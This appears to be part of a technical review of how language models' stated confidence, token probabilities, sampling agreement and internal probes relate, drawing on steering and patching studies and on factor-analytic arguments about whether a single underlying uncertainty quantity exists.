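The results of Kumaran and colleagues allow a rough estimate for stated confidence and token probability. For Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, the length-normalised log-probability of the answer explained 8.4% of the variance in stated confidence, a correlation of 0.29.

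The attenuation formula needs the reliability of both scores. For a fixed prompt, that of the log-probability is close to 1. The reliability of stated confidence can't be much below 0.48, because log-probabilities and the model's hidden states together predicted about 48% of its variance in cross-validation, and nobody can predict random error. The calculation also assumes that the errors of the two scores are unrelated and that the relationship is linear. At the lower limit, the corrected correlation is

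$$\frac{0.29}{\sqrt{0.48\times 1}}\approx 0.42$$

Shared variance rises from 8% to about 17%. If stated confidence is as repeatable as in *Look It Up*, where its reliability was 0.86, the corrected correlation is only 0.31. Random error therefore explains little of the weak agreement between these two measures.

Even if stated confidence has a reliability of only 0.48, the log-probability's reliability would have to be as low as about 0.175 for the corrected correlation to reach 1. Reliability might be that low across very different prompts, but the correction formula would then be unsuitable. It treats every change as random error, and random error wouldn't improve the AUROC in all 20 combinations. If a new prompt changes what a score measures, researchers should choose the prompt that fits their question and compare both measures under it.

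Unreliability could matter much more for measures that use few samples. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between stated confidence and semantic entropy on trivia, using five answers per question. If the reliability were 0.38 for the entropy and 1 for stated confidence, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation to 0.64. This estimate is rough because the 0.38 comes from an invented spread of questions and applies to the agreement rate rather than to semantic entropy. Both scores also came from the same five answers, so their errors may not be independent.

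## Whether the measures read a shared internal signal

Random error explains little of the weak agreement between stated confidence and token probabilities. Both might still come from one internal signal that the model converts into each measure differently, or each might come from its own signal. Correlations between the scores can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have begun to look at the hidden states from which models compute the scores.

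### Methods for finding a signal inside a model

Each token position in a language model can attend to the hidden states at earlier positions but not later ones, so information only moves forward through the text.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. To get the vector, researchers usually average the hidden states from answers with high stated confidence and subtract the average from answers with low stated confidence. They then add a multiple of the difference:

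$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}})$$

Researchers can test whether a direction in the model's hidden state can influence stated confidence by shifting the state along that direction and checking whether confidence rises. Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Researchers first damage the input, for example by replacing the answer with an uninformative average, and then restore the original state at one position and layer. If the original output returns, that state held enough information to produce it. In attention blocking, researchers prevent one position from attending to another and check whether the output changes.

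Variance partitioning leaves the model alone. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in a score that a regression predicts on questions it wasn't fitted to. To find out whether hidden states contain anything about stated confidence that token probabilities don't, researchers fit one regression with the token probabilities and another with both:

$$\Delta R^2=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{token probabilities}}$$

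### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers who study human and animal decisions distinguish two sources of confidence. First-order confidence is read from the signal that produced the choice. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the choice, which may use some of the same information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

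In the Baghdad example, a first-order report would be 90 because the model gave the Tigris a probability of 0.90. A second-order report would depend on how well "Tigris" seems to fit the question after the model has answered, so it could be 95 or 40. If stated confidence is first-order, its weak correlation with logit-based scores must come from noise, a coarse scale or a badly chosen score. If it is second-order, some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurement.

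A purely first-order system always chooses the answer it finds most probable, so it can never rate that answer below a rival. Kumaran and colleagues argue from this that such a system can't detect its own errors, which goes a little too far. The most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.30, and the system could then correctly report that it is probably wrong.

### How Gemma 3 arrives at its stated confidence

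The correlation of 0.29 between Gemma 3's log-probabilities and its stated confidence comes from a study by Kumaran and colleagues. They tested whether the model computes its confidence only when prompted to state it, or evaluates the answer earlier and then retrieves the result.

Their prompt showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had given in an earlier run, followed by a line break. The prompt then asked the model to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". Since the line break comes before the request, the model's hidden state at the line break can't depend on the request.

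The steering vector was computed by contrasting 25 answers labelled "Almost certain" with 25 labelled "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the vector couldn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effects peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, or at the colon just before the answer, where the hidden state produces the answer's first token.

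The other experiments fit a sequence of three steps:

1. The line break gathers information from the answer. Blocking it from reading the answer changed the stated confidence in about 20% of cases, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28.
2. The hidden state at the line break stores an evaluation. When they replaced the answer with an average, stated confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.
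3. The final colon retrieves the evaluation. Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

The state at the line break might have stored the content of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. Researchers tested this by copying the state from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence the model stated, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect.

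The attention-blocking results in the list come from a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also reached the colon through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Blocking all later positions from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and blocking all of them except the line break changed 40%. Kumaran and colleagues call storage and later retrieval the dominant route, which seems overstated if so much of the information bypasses the line break.

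The line break also mattered in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on maths and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But replacing the line break's state with an average had no effect in Magistral, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer and writing it produce the same hidden states. That is true if the preceding text is identical, but here it wasn't, because the prompt that originally produced the answers began with the confidence instructions. The experiments therefore show that the model forms an evaluation when it reads a finished answer. It may well form one during writing too, but they didn't test that directly.

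### What token probabilities leave unexplained

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how well different predictors explain stated confidence:

| Predictors of stated confidence | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the answer's tokens | 8% |
| Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities | 10% |
| The six summaries and the hidden state at the line break | 48% |
| Hidden state at the line break alone, in a separate analysis | about 75% |
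| Hidden state just before the answer, in the same separate analysis | about 20% |

The six summaries are the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over the answer's tokens, and the values for its first and last tokens. Adding the hidden state to these summaries gives a gain of 38 percentage points, which is probably an underestimate because the same state reached about 75% in the separate analysis. The two analyses penalised large regression weights differently, which can matter a lot with thousands of activations and only 3,000 questions.

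The 75% also lowers the earlier limit on how much random error could explain, because it means the reliability of stated confidence for this prompt is at least about 0.75. The corrected correlation is then at most 0.33, instead of 0.42. Ratings from the two prompts, one with the confidence instructions before the answer and the other after it, correlated at 0.63. Using that as the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.37.

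Kumaran and colleagues take these results as support for second-order confidence. The results show that stated confidence isn't a readout of the answer's token probabilities. But a first-order signal needn't be the probability of one string, and none of the six summaries adds up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings or includes the probabilities of rival answers. TriviaQA answers are usually only a few tokens long, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A stricter test would measure how much of the 38 points remains after adding semantic entropy or the share of samples that agree with the answer.

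Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. The mean log-probability predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, the log-probability was no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. Stated confidence and the verdicts therefore share information that the log-probability lacks. This information could come from a separate evaluation of the answer or from a better estimate of how strongly the model favours it over the alternatives, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

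### Confidence and the decision to abstain

With multiple-choice questions, an answer's probability doesn't depend on how the model words it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, after adjusting the temperature to improve calibration. In a separate run, they showed the model its choice and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-label scale. Finally, they repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

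The adjusted probabilities correlated with stated confidence at 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the model. Without the temperature adjustment, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.23, although the logits were the same. The adjustment is guaranteed to preserve the order of the questions only when there are two options, though Kumaran and colleagues treat it as leaving the order unchanged. For example, if one question has a split of 0.60 to 0.40 between two options, and another has a top option at 0.65 and three equally likely alternatives, a temperature of 5 changes the top probabilities to 0.52 and 0.32, reversing the order.

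In all four models, stated confidence and the adjusted probability each helped predict abstention when the regression already included the other. Adding stated confidence raised pseudo-$R^2$, a version of $R^2$ for yes-or-no outcomes, by 0.035 to 0.064, and adding the probability raised it by 0.031 to 0.087. But stated confidence was hardly better than chance at detecting errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probability. Stated confidence seems to add information about the model's behaviour more than about the correct answer.

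The models also had very different thresholds for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence, measured by the adjusted probability, was 77%. The threshold was about 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

Steering changed how often Gemma abstained, from 28% of the questions without steering to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. With the push towards high confidence, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

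It's less clear that the vector represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it by contrasting questions where the best option was far ahead of the abstention option with questions where it was only slightly ahead, so it may partly be a direction for abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstention to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, abstention included. The shift in probability is therefore close to being the decision itself, and finding that it accounts for most of the effect does little to explain the cause.

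They then examined Gemma's hidden state just before the answer, using the run without an abstention option:

| Score | $R^2$ from the hidden state | $\Delta R^2$ beyond the other score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Adjusted probability | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Adding the other score to a regression that already included the hidden state improved the regression by less than 0.003. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the hidden state predicted neither score. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model has a multidimensional representation of confidence and that both scores are "lossy readouts" of it.

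The 0.45 is unsurprising, because the model computes the probabilities of the options from this state. The 0.27 is more informative, because it shows that the state contains something about stated confidence that the probability of the chosen option doesn't capture. This could be a separate evaluation or a habit, such as choosing lower labels for questions about scientific awards.

A hypothetical example shows why the added $R^2$ can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared confidence signal and a component of its own that has 1.7 times the signal's variance. If these components are unrelated to each other and to the signal, the scores correlate at $1/2.7=0.37$, the value for Gemma. If the hidden state also encodes both components, it can raise the $R^2$ for either score by as much as 0.86. The state is multidimensional even though there is only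 one confidence signal. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with second-order confidence but don't uniquely establish it.

The hidden state also predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.75 after the researchers controlled for both scores, all four option probabilities, the margin between the top two options and the entropy. A near tie between two answers therefore doesn't fully explain when Gemma abstains. The researchers don't know what additional information the hidden state contains.

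### Why the position before the answer matters in only one study

Steering just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence in the trivia experiments, but steering at the corresponding position had a large effect on abstention. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Stated confidence | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trivia with a free-form answer | Four options, plus abstention |
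| What the model has read by then | The question | The question and all the options |
| Variance in stated confidence predicted there | About 20% | 39% |
| Output that steering could change | A label many tokens later | The next token |
| Effect of steering there | None | Abstention from 66.5% to 7.0% |

The last two rows largely resolve the apparent conflict. When a model chooses between answering and abstaining, it computes its choice from the hidden state at the position where it chooses. The equivalent position in the trivia experiments is the final colon, where the model produces its confidence label and where steering also worked. Kumaran and colleagues didn't report that steering before the answer changed stated confidence in the multiple-choice task, so the two results don't contradict each other.

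The hidden state probably predicts more in the multiple-choice task because the model can compare the options before choosing one. With an open question, the model hasn't yet produced an answer to evaluate.

In the abstention study, stated confidence came from a separate run, so the hidden state before the answer took no part in producing it. The hidden state predicts stated confidence because both runs contain the same question and options, so the model may compute similar things each time. "Readout" is therefore a metaphor here. Kumaran and colleagues describe their diagram of the process as a functional scheme, not a claim about how information flows within one run.

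Researchers could test the connection directly by steering the model's internal state before it answers a multiple-choice question, holding the answer fixed, and asking for its confidence later in the same run. If steering changed both the answer probabilities and the stated confidence, the state before the answer would influence both measures. If it changed only the answer probabilities, the case for a separate evaluation after the answer would be stronger.

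### One confidence direction across datasets

A steering vector from maths problems would be of little use on science questions if models represented confidence differently for each subject. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, using the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek R1. These models often propose an answer, write "Wait" and check it again. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning texts the answer never changed, although the models proposed it about five to nine times on average.

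After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence about the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. They took the average of the digits, weighted by the model's probability for each, as the confidence score. They split the proposals at the median score and computed a direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of 100 low-confidence proposals from that of 100 high-confidence ones. They did this separately for five datasets, three of maths problems and two of multiple-choice questions about science and other subjects. Within each model, the directions from any two datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

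Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. That is close agreement, but it may partly come from where the researchers measured. They took the hidden state at the end of the inserted sentence, where the model is about to produce a digit, so the directions could share a representation of the upcoming high digit as well as one of confidence. They also tried a scale from 1 to 100 and the words "low", "medium" and "high", and report that the direction was robust to the wording.

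The confidence direction also changed how likely the model was to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But". For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. The table gives the gap between the effects of steering in opposite directions, using the best vector for each purpose:

| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
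|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction affects backtracking about as much as a direction built to affect it, while the commitment direction has much less effect on stated confidence. If backtracking and stated confidence depended on exactly the same quantity, both directions should affect both behaviours.

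Stated confidence and commitment had a Spearman correlation of 0.15 across proposals and 0.22 within individual reasoning texts. The highest possible correlations were 0.59 and 0.57, because commitment is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals aren't final. The observed values are low even against those limits, although steering along one direction changes both behaviours. Two behaviours can share an internal influence and still correlate weakly, because each also depends on many other things.

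### Separate directions for ambiguity and other kinds of doubt

Uncertainty may also have several internal forms. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) constructed four directions, one each for ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They sorted words that express doubt or certainty into these four categories. They then used the average effect of an intermediate hidden state on the final layer to work out which change in that state would make each word more likely. To get each category's direction, they subtracted the average change for certainty words from the average change for doubt words.

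The four final directions are at right angles to one another, but this isn't evidence that the model keeps four kinds of uncertainty separate. If $B$ is the matrix of original directions, the method replaces it with

$$U=B(B^\top B)^{-1/2}$$

which makes any set of independent directions orthogonal. Suppose there were just two, for ambiguity and incomplete information, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The formula would turn each by about 27 degrees, and they would end up at right angles. The number of directions also follows from the number of categories that Braun and colleagues chose.

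They did a more relevant preliminary test with pairs of short prompts that induced one kind of uncertainty without naming it. The difference in hidden states for ambiguity made words such as "ambiguous" more likely. The difference for conflicting evidence made "controversial" and "contentious" more likely, and the difference for incomplete information did the same for "cannot" and "unable". This suggests that the model distinguishes these situations, at least in the words it is likely to use. It doesn't show that each kind of uncertainty separately affects stated confidence or the spread of sampled answers.

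Braun and colleagues report that intervening along the directions can make a model hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. Their overall uncertainty score combines the four directions into one number and multiplies it by the mean token entropy of the reasoning. They assume that the two carry different information, based partly on the abstention results.

A model could have separate directions for different kinds of doubt and also one general direction for confidence. An ambiguous question and a missing fact might produce different hidden states that both lower overall confidence. The direction that Cheng and colleagues found could represent this overall confidence, or it could mix several kinds of doubt that their high and low groups didn't distinguish.

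The ambiguity direction could be useful in a test that treats ambiguity and lack of knowledge as separate traits. It should respond to a clear difference in ambiguity when the facts are familiar, and much less to obscure facts in a clearly worded question. Researchers should run this test on the original directions, before making them orthogonal.

### Probes that pick up the model's own verdict

A probe trained to predict correctness may learn whether the model will accept its answer, instead of whether the answer is right. The two labels overlap. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to verify its own trivia answers, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. A probe that recovered these verdicts perfectly, and contained nothing else, would predict correctness with an AUROC of

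$$\frac{0.98+(1-0.68)}{2}=0.65$$

A probe that also recovered how firmly the model held each verdict could score higher.

Kumaran and colleagues removed this overlap by looking only at wrong answers, so that correctness did not vary. A probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer still separated the errors Gemma later accepted from those it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96 in two analyses. That hidden state came before the request to verify, so the model's judgement was largely in place before the request. An ordinary correctness probe could pick up that judgement and appear to detect whether the answer is true.

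The reverse check tests a correctness probe only on answers that the model accepts. Given Gemma's accuracy of 75.5%, about 18% of these answers would be wrong. A probe that had learned only the model's yes-or-no verdict would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this set. A clearly higher AUROC would have to come from finer differences in the model's judgement or from other information about correctness.

There is modest evidence that the hidden state contains information beyond the verdict. For wrong answers that Gemma later changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.614. Log-probability, stated confidence and verdict strength combined did no better than chance, at 0.475. In the abstention study, however, a correctness probe reached only 0.59, and the part of its output not already in the two confidence scores didn't help predict abstention.

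This overlap is evidence of a shared signal, though it is a problem for anyone who wants an independent error detector. P(True) comes from asking a model whether its answer is right. When Kumaran and colleagues damaged the information about the answer, restoring the state at the line break partly restored error detection as well. The same position therefore influences both stated confidence and judgements like P(True). They didn't show that this position also determines token probabilities or how much repeated answers vary.

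### What decoding and steering can't prove

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses that information. Kumaran and colleagues could predict stated confidence from the hidden states at both the token after the line break and the colon inside the confidence instructions, but steering at those positions had no effect. A probe can also combine information that the model never combines. If a hidden state encodes a question's topic and length separately, and both are related to confidence, a regression can combine them into a good confidence score. The bag-of-words classifier of Ghosh and colleagues shows how much can be predicted from the question's wording alone.

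A null result is also hard to interpret. In Magistral, replacing the state at the line break had no effect because the model could get the information elsewhere. A position that seems to have no influence may be one of several that can each supply the information.

Successful steering shows that changing the hidden state can change the output, but the direction might represent something broader than confidence. A direction for an emphatic style could raise stated confidence and make "Wait" less likely without changing how the model evaluates its answer. That would explain the transfer to backtracking. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that steering also affected how confident the reasoning sounded.

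Steering may also produce states that wouldn't occur naturally. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their steered states stayed within the natural range. But at the stronger setting, the steered states at the line break had cosine similarities of 0.992 and 0.994 with the originals, while 95% of pairs of unmodified states had similarities of at least 0.998. A comparable change at the next token had no effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result. Even so, strong steering may reveal more about the effects a direction can have than about its usual role.

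A confidence direction separates hidden states with high confidence ratings from those with low ones, whereas distance from a decision boundary measures how far a state is from one that would produce a different answer. To test whether the two are related, researchers could find the smallest change in a hidden state that flips the answer to each question, then correlate its size with stated confidence, agreement among samples and the output of a correctness probe.

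## Whether weak agreement shows that there is no single quantity

Without direct measurements of that kind, the case against a single underlying quantity rests mostly on weak correlations. The argument is short:

1. If one latent quantity drove all the measures, they would agree strongly.
2. They don't agree strongly.
3. Therefore no such quantity exists.

Not all researchers conclude that there is no single quantity. Ghosh and colleagues write that their three kinds of measure "do not behave like interchangeable readings of one quantity". That is a weaker claim, since two readings of the same quantity aren't interchangeable if one is noisier or coarser. Pawitan and Holmes make a stronger claim, taking overconfidence and the effects of rewording as signs that current models lack "any internally coherent sense of confidence".

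The second premise is true of some pairs of measures and false of others. On individual questions, stated confidence usually agrees weakly with the other kinds of measure. But *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty measures for automatic grading, reports average correlations mostly above 0.5, with the highest among measures that rely on similar evidence, such as how often each answer occurs. The argument therefore applies mainly to stated confidence, and its weak point is the first premise.

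### Weak agreement about something that exists

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the same 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls. One task was to count the words that give specific information, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the total number of words. Apart from borderline cases, every transcript has a definite share of such words. Yet the models' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.85 for sentiment, which is much vaguer.

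The first premise would imply that the transcripts have no share of specific words. The better explanation for the weak agreement is that language models are bad at counting words in long texts. This example compares seven models answering one prompt rather than several measures of one model, but in both cases it is a mistake to infer from weak agreement that there is no quantity to measure.

The one-factor model shows how weak the agreement can be. Each measure's score $x_i$, rescaled to have a variance of 1, is the sum of a part that comes from the latent quantity $F$ and a part that doesn't:

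$$x_i=\lambda_i F+e_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between the measure and the latent quantity. The remainder $e_i$ contains random error and anything else that affects only this measure. If the remainders are unrelated to $F$ and to each other, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$$

Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for token probability, 0.7 for agreement among samples, 0.4 for stated confidence and 0.6 for a probe. The correlations are then:

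| | Sample agreement | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Sample agreement | | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence | | | 0.24 |

All four measures here depend on one quantity, yet three of the six correlations are below 0.35, so the first premise is false as stated.

### The pattern matters more than the strength

The one-factor model does make a strong prediction, but it concerns the pattern of the correlations. Four measures can form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the product of all four loadings:

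- Token probability with sample agreement, and stated confidence with the probe: $0.56\times0.24=0.1344$
- Token probability with stated confidence, and sample agreement with the probe: $0.32\times0.42=0.1344$
- Token probability with the probe, and sample agreement with stated confidence: $0.48\times0.28=0.1344$

Suppose that token probability and sample agreement correlate at 0.6, stated confidence and the probe also correlate at 0.6, and the other four correlations are 0.1. The four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01. One factor with unrelated remainders would make all three products equal to the product of the four loadings, so it can't produce these correlations.

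Raising the correlations doesn't necessarily make the single-factor model fit. If the two values of 0.6 become 0.9 and the four values of 0.1 become 0.6, every pair of measures agrees fairly well, but the products are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36, and the model requires them to be equal. But four measures that all correlate at 0.09 fit the model perfectly, with loadings of 0.3.

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who developed rank correlation, used this test on mental abilities early in the twentieth century. The differences between the products are called tetrad differences, and a one-factor theory predicts that they are all zero. According to *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on the supposed general factor of intelligence, larger and more varied data refuted Spearman's original one-factor theory.

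Tetrad differences computed from real data also contain sampling error. For the correlations in the table, and with normally distributed scores, the standard error would be about 0.02 with 500 questions and 0.05 with 100. Weakly correlated measures are harder to test. If two opposite pairs each had a correlation of 0.2 and the other four pairs 0.05, the products would be 0.04 and 0.0025, a difference of 0.0375. With 200 questions the standard error is again about 0.02, so a researcher would often miss that one factor doesn't fit.

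### A better argument from weak agreement

Someone who doubts that there is a single quantity can reply that a loading of 0.4 is low. If the latent quantity explains only 16% of the variation in stated confidence, it seems misleading to say that stated confidence measures it. This suggests a more careful premise: if one quantity were the main source of the repeatable variation in every measure, the measures would correlate strongly after correction for unreliability.

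That premise is true under the one-factor model. Let $s_i$ be the share of measure $i$'s repeatable variation that comes from the common quantity. The corrected correlation between measures $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{s_is_j}$, so it is above one half if both shares are.

For Gemma 3, the correlation between stated confidence and the log-probability of the answer stayed below 0.4 even after correction, so at least one of the two scores must get most of its repeatable variation from something they don't share. The log-probability also depends on how the model words its answer, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the weak correlation. On four-option questions, where wording doesn't matter, the correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option was hardly higher.

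This version of the argument is sound, but it shows only that these scores don't mainly measure a single quantity. Some quantity could still influence all of them.

### Whether anyone has run the test

Nobody seems to have published a tetrad test or factor analysis of these uncertainty measures. Agnimo and colleagues came closest by clustering measures that rank responses similarly, but clustering doesn't test whether one factor could explain all the correlations.

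Judging from their results, four of the scores probably fail the test. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability correlate at 0.78 or more, and the two length-related scores, token count and the attention score, correlate at 0.61. The product of these correlations is at least 0.48, so a single factor would require the correlations between probability scores and length-related scores to average at least 0.69. Because that is higher than 0.61, the clustering should have joined a length-related score to the probability scores first, but it joined the two length-related scores to each other first.

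Failing the one-factor test wouldn't show that there are two kinds of uncertainty, because one of the scores is just the number of tokens. Measures that share an input also share errors, which violates the model's assumption that the parts of the measures the factor doesn't explain are unrelated. The same problem affects the strongly correlated groups in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*. A failed test rules out a one-factor model with that assumption, but a model with one latent quantity and effects from shared methods may still fit the data.

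Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of verbal, probe and sampling measures can't show whether there is a single quantity, because it has only three kinds of measure. If all three correlations are positive, one can nearly always find three loadings on a single factor that reproduce them. The signs of the correlations can still contradict a single factor, since it implies that their product is $(\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3)^2$, which can't be negative. Among the three verbal formats, the product was negative, because the correlation between the number and the answer-or-pass decision was negative (95% confidence interval −0.111 to −0.030) and the other two were positive.

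Taken at face value, the correlations imply that the three verbal formats don't reflect a single quantity, but the negative correlation may come only from differences between models. If the models that state higher numbers also pass more often, combining all the models can produce a negative correlation even when the two formats agree within each model. The evidence against a single quantity would be convincing only if the product of the three correlations were negative within single models and tasks.

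A fair test would take one measure of each kind, compute each from its own samples and prompts, and use at least several hundred questions from one task and one model. Finding that the first component of a factor analysis explains a lot of the variance isn't enough, because this can happen even when the measures are weakly correlated. If four measures all correlate at 0.2, the first component explains 40% of the variance, compared with 25% if they are unrelated. *g, a Statistical Myth* makes this point with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, where a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

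### Thomson's objection

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, argued for decades that even a successful one-factor test proves little. In his model, scores depend on many small, independent causes, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

Applied to uncertainty, the causes could be features such as a rare name, an old date, an unusual phrase or two similar-looking options. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, all independent and equally strong. Token probability responds to 640, sample agreement to 490, stated confidence to 160 and the probe to 360. If each measure's selection is random, the expected correlation between measures that respond to shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the $N$ causes is

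$$r_{ij}=\frac{p_ip_jN}{\sqrt{p_iN\,p_jN}}=\sqrt{p_ip_j}$$

The correlation between token probability and sample agreement is $\sqrt{0.64\times0.49}=0.56$. This and the other five correlations match the one-factor table exactly, although no single quantity is involved.

*g, a Statistical Myth* shows that this can happen with simulated data too. The simulation generated scores on 11 tests for 1,000 imaginary people from 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. One factor described 48% of the variance in the scores, and a standard statistical test gave no evidence against a single factor (p = 0.709). Over 1,000 repetitions with new selections of abilities, the factor described 29% of the variance on average.

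*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman against Thomson, who attributed the zero tetrad differences to chance. Tredoux points out that they depend on Thomson's assumptions that every bond can contribute to any test and that each test has a fixed probability of using each bond. On Tredoux's account, the bonds are just general ability divided into small parts.

The reply has some force here too, because if all 1,000 causes make the model less sure, their total is a kind of general uncertainty. But the model need not compute that total, so there may be no single internal state that researchers could find and change. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the two theories of intelligence, and its abstract describes them as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

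*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests that the geometry of the data may partly distinguish a single factor from many independent causes, though it allows that the idea may have a flaw. If each question is a point whose coordinates are its four scores, a single factor would put the points on a line once the noise is removed, while a large number of independent causes would scatter them in every direction. This works only if the part of each score that the factor doesn't explain is noise, because a repeatable component that affects only one measure would also scatter the points.

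Experiments could be more decisive. Changing a single common quantity should shift all four measures in proportion to their loadings, whereas changing one of Thomson's causes should shift only the measures that depend on it.

Even if the measures do share a single common cause, it might be answer length or topic rather than uncertainty. Similarly, the dominant factor in benchmark scores seemed to reflect model size, and it disappeared when Kearns accounted for size separately.

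### Four readings of the weak correlations

If weak correlations don't settle the matter, what could explain them? There are at least four candidates, and they predict different results:

| Reading | Repeated measurement | Correlations between measures with separate inputs | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity, noisy channels | Averaging over repeats and formats brings the measures together | Equal products of opposite pairs | Changing the quantity moves every measure |
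| Several internal quantities | Each measure is repeatable, but averaging doesn't bring them together | Separate groups remain | One change moves some measures and another moves the rest |
| No stable quantity apart from the elicitation | The same prompt gives similar scores, but a new format reorders the questions | High only between similar prompts | Changes made before the request have no consistent effect across formats |
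| Summaries of one output distribution | Only sampling adds random error | Nearly perfect with two likely answers, lower with more | A change that leaves the distribution alone leaves every measure alone |

On one reading, the measures agree weakly because each distorts the same quantity in a different way. In the strongest form of this reading, the model evaluates its answer once. Token probability adds the effects of wording, sampling adds random error, stated confidence rounds the result, and a probe adds errors from its training. Each distortion can be reduced, which should raise the correlations. For example, asking for one-word answers should bring token probability closer to the other measures.

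The activation experiments on Gemma 3 give this reading some support because the state at one line break affected both the model's stated confidence and its judgement of whether its answer was right. The main problem with the reading is that much of the disagreement isn't random. Gemma's hidden states predicted its stated confidence far better than the answer's log-probability did. Defenders can still call this difference distortion, but if they do so for every repeatable difference without explaining its source, no correlation could count against their view.

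Uncertainty measures may agree weakly because a model has several internal quantities. It could track how strongly it prefers an answer and separately evaluate the answer it has given. Both signals could be precise and still correlate weakly. Strong evidence for separate quantities would be a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes stated confidence but not the answer probabilities, and another changes the answer probabilities but not stated confidence.

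The steering experiments on reasoning models provide only partial evidence for separate quantities. A commitment direction changed backtracking much more than stated confidence, but the confidence direction changed both. A single quantity could produce the same result if stated confidence responded less to small changes in it. The groups of measures in published correlation tables are also weak evidence for separate quantities, because they mostly consist of measures that share inputs.

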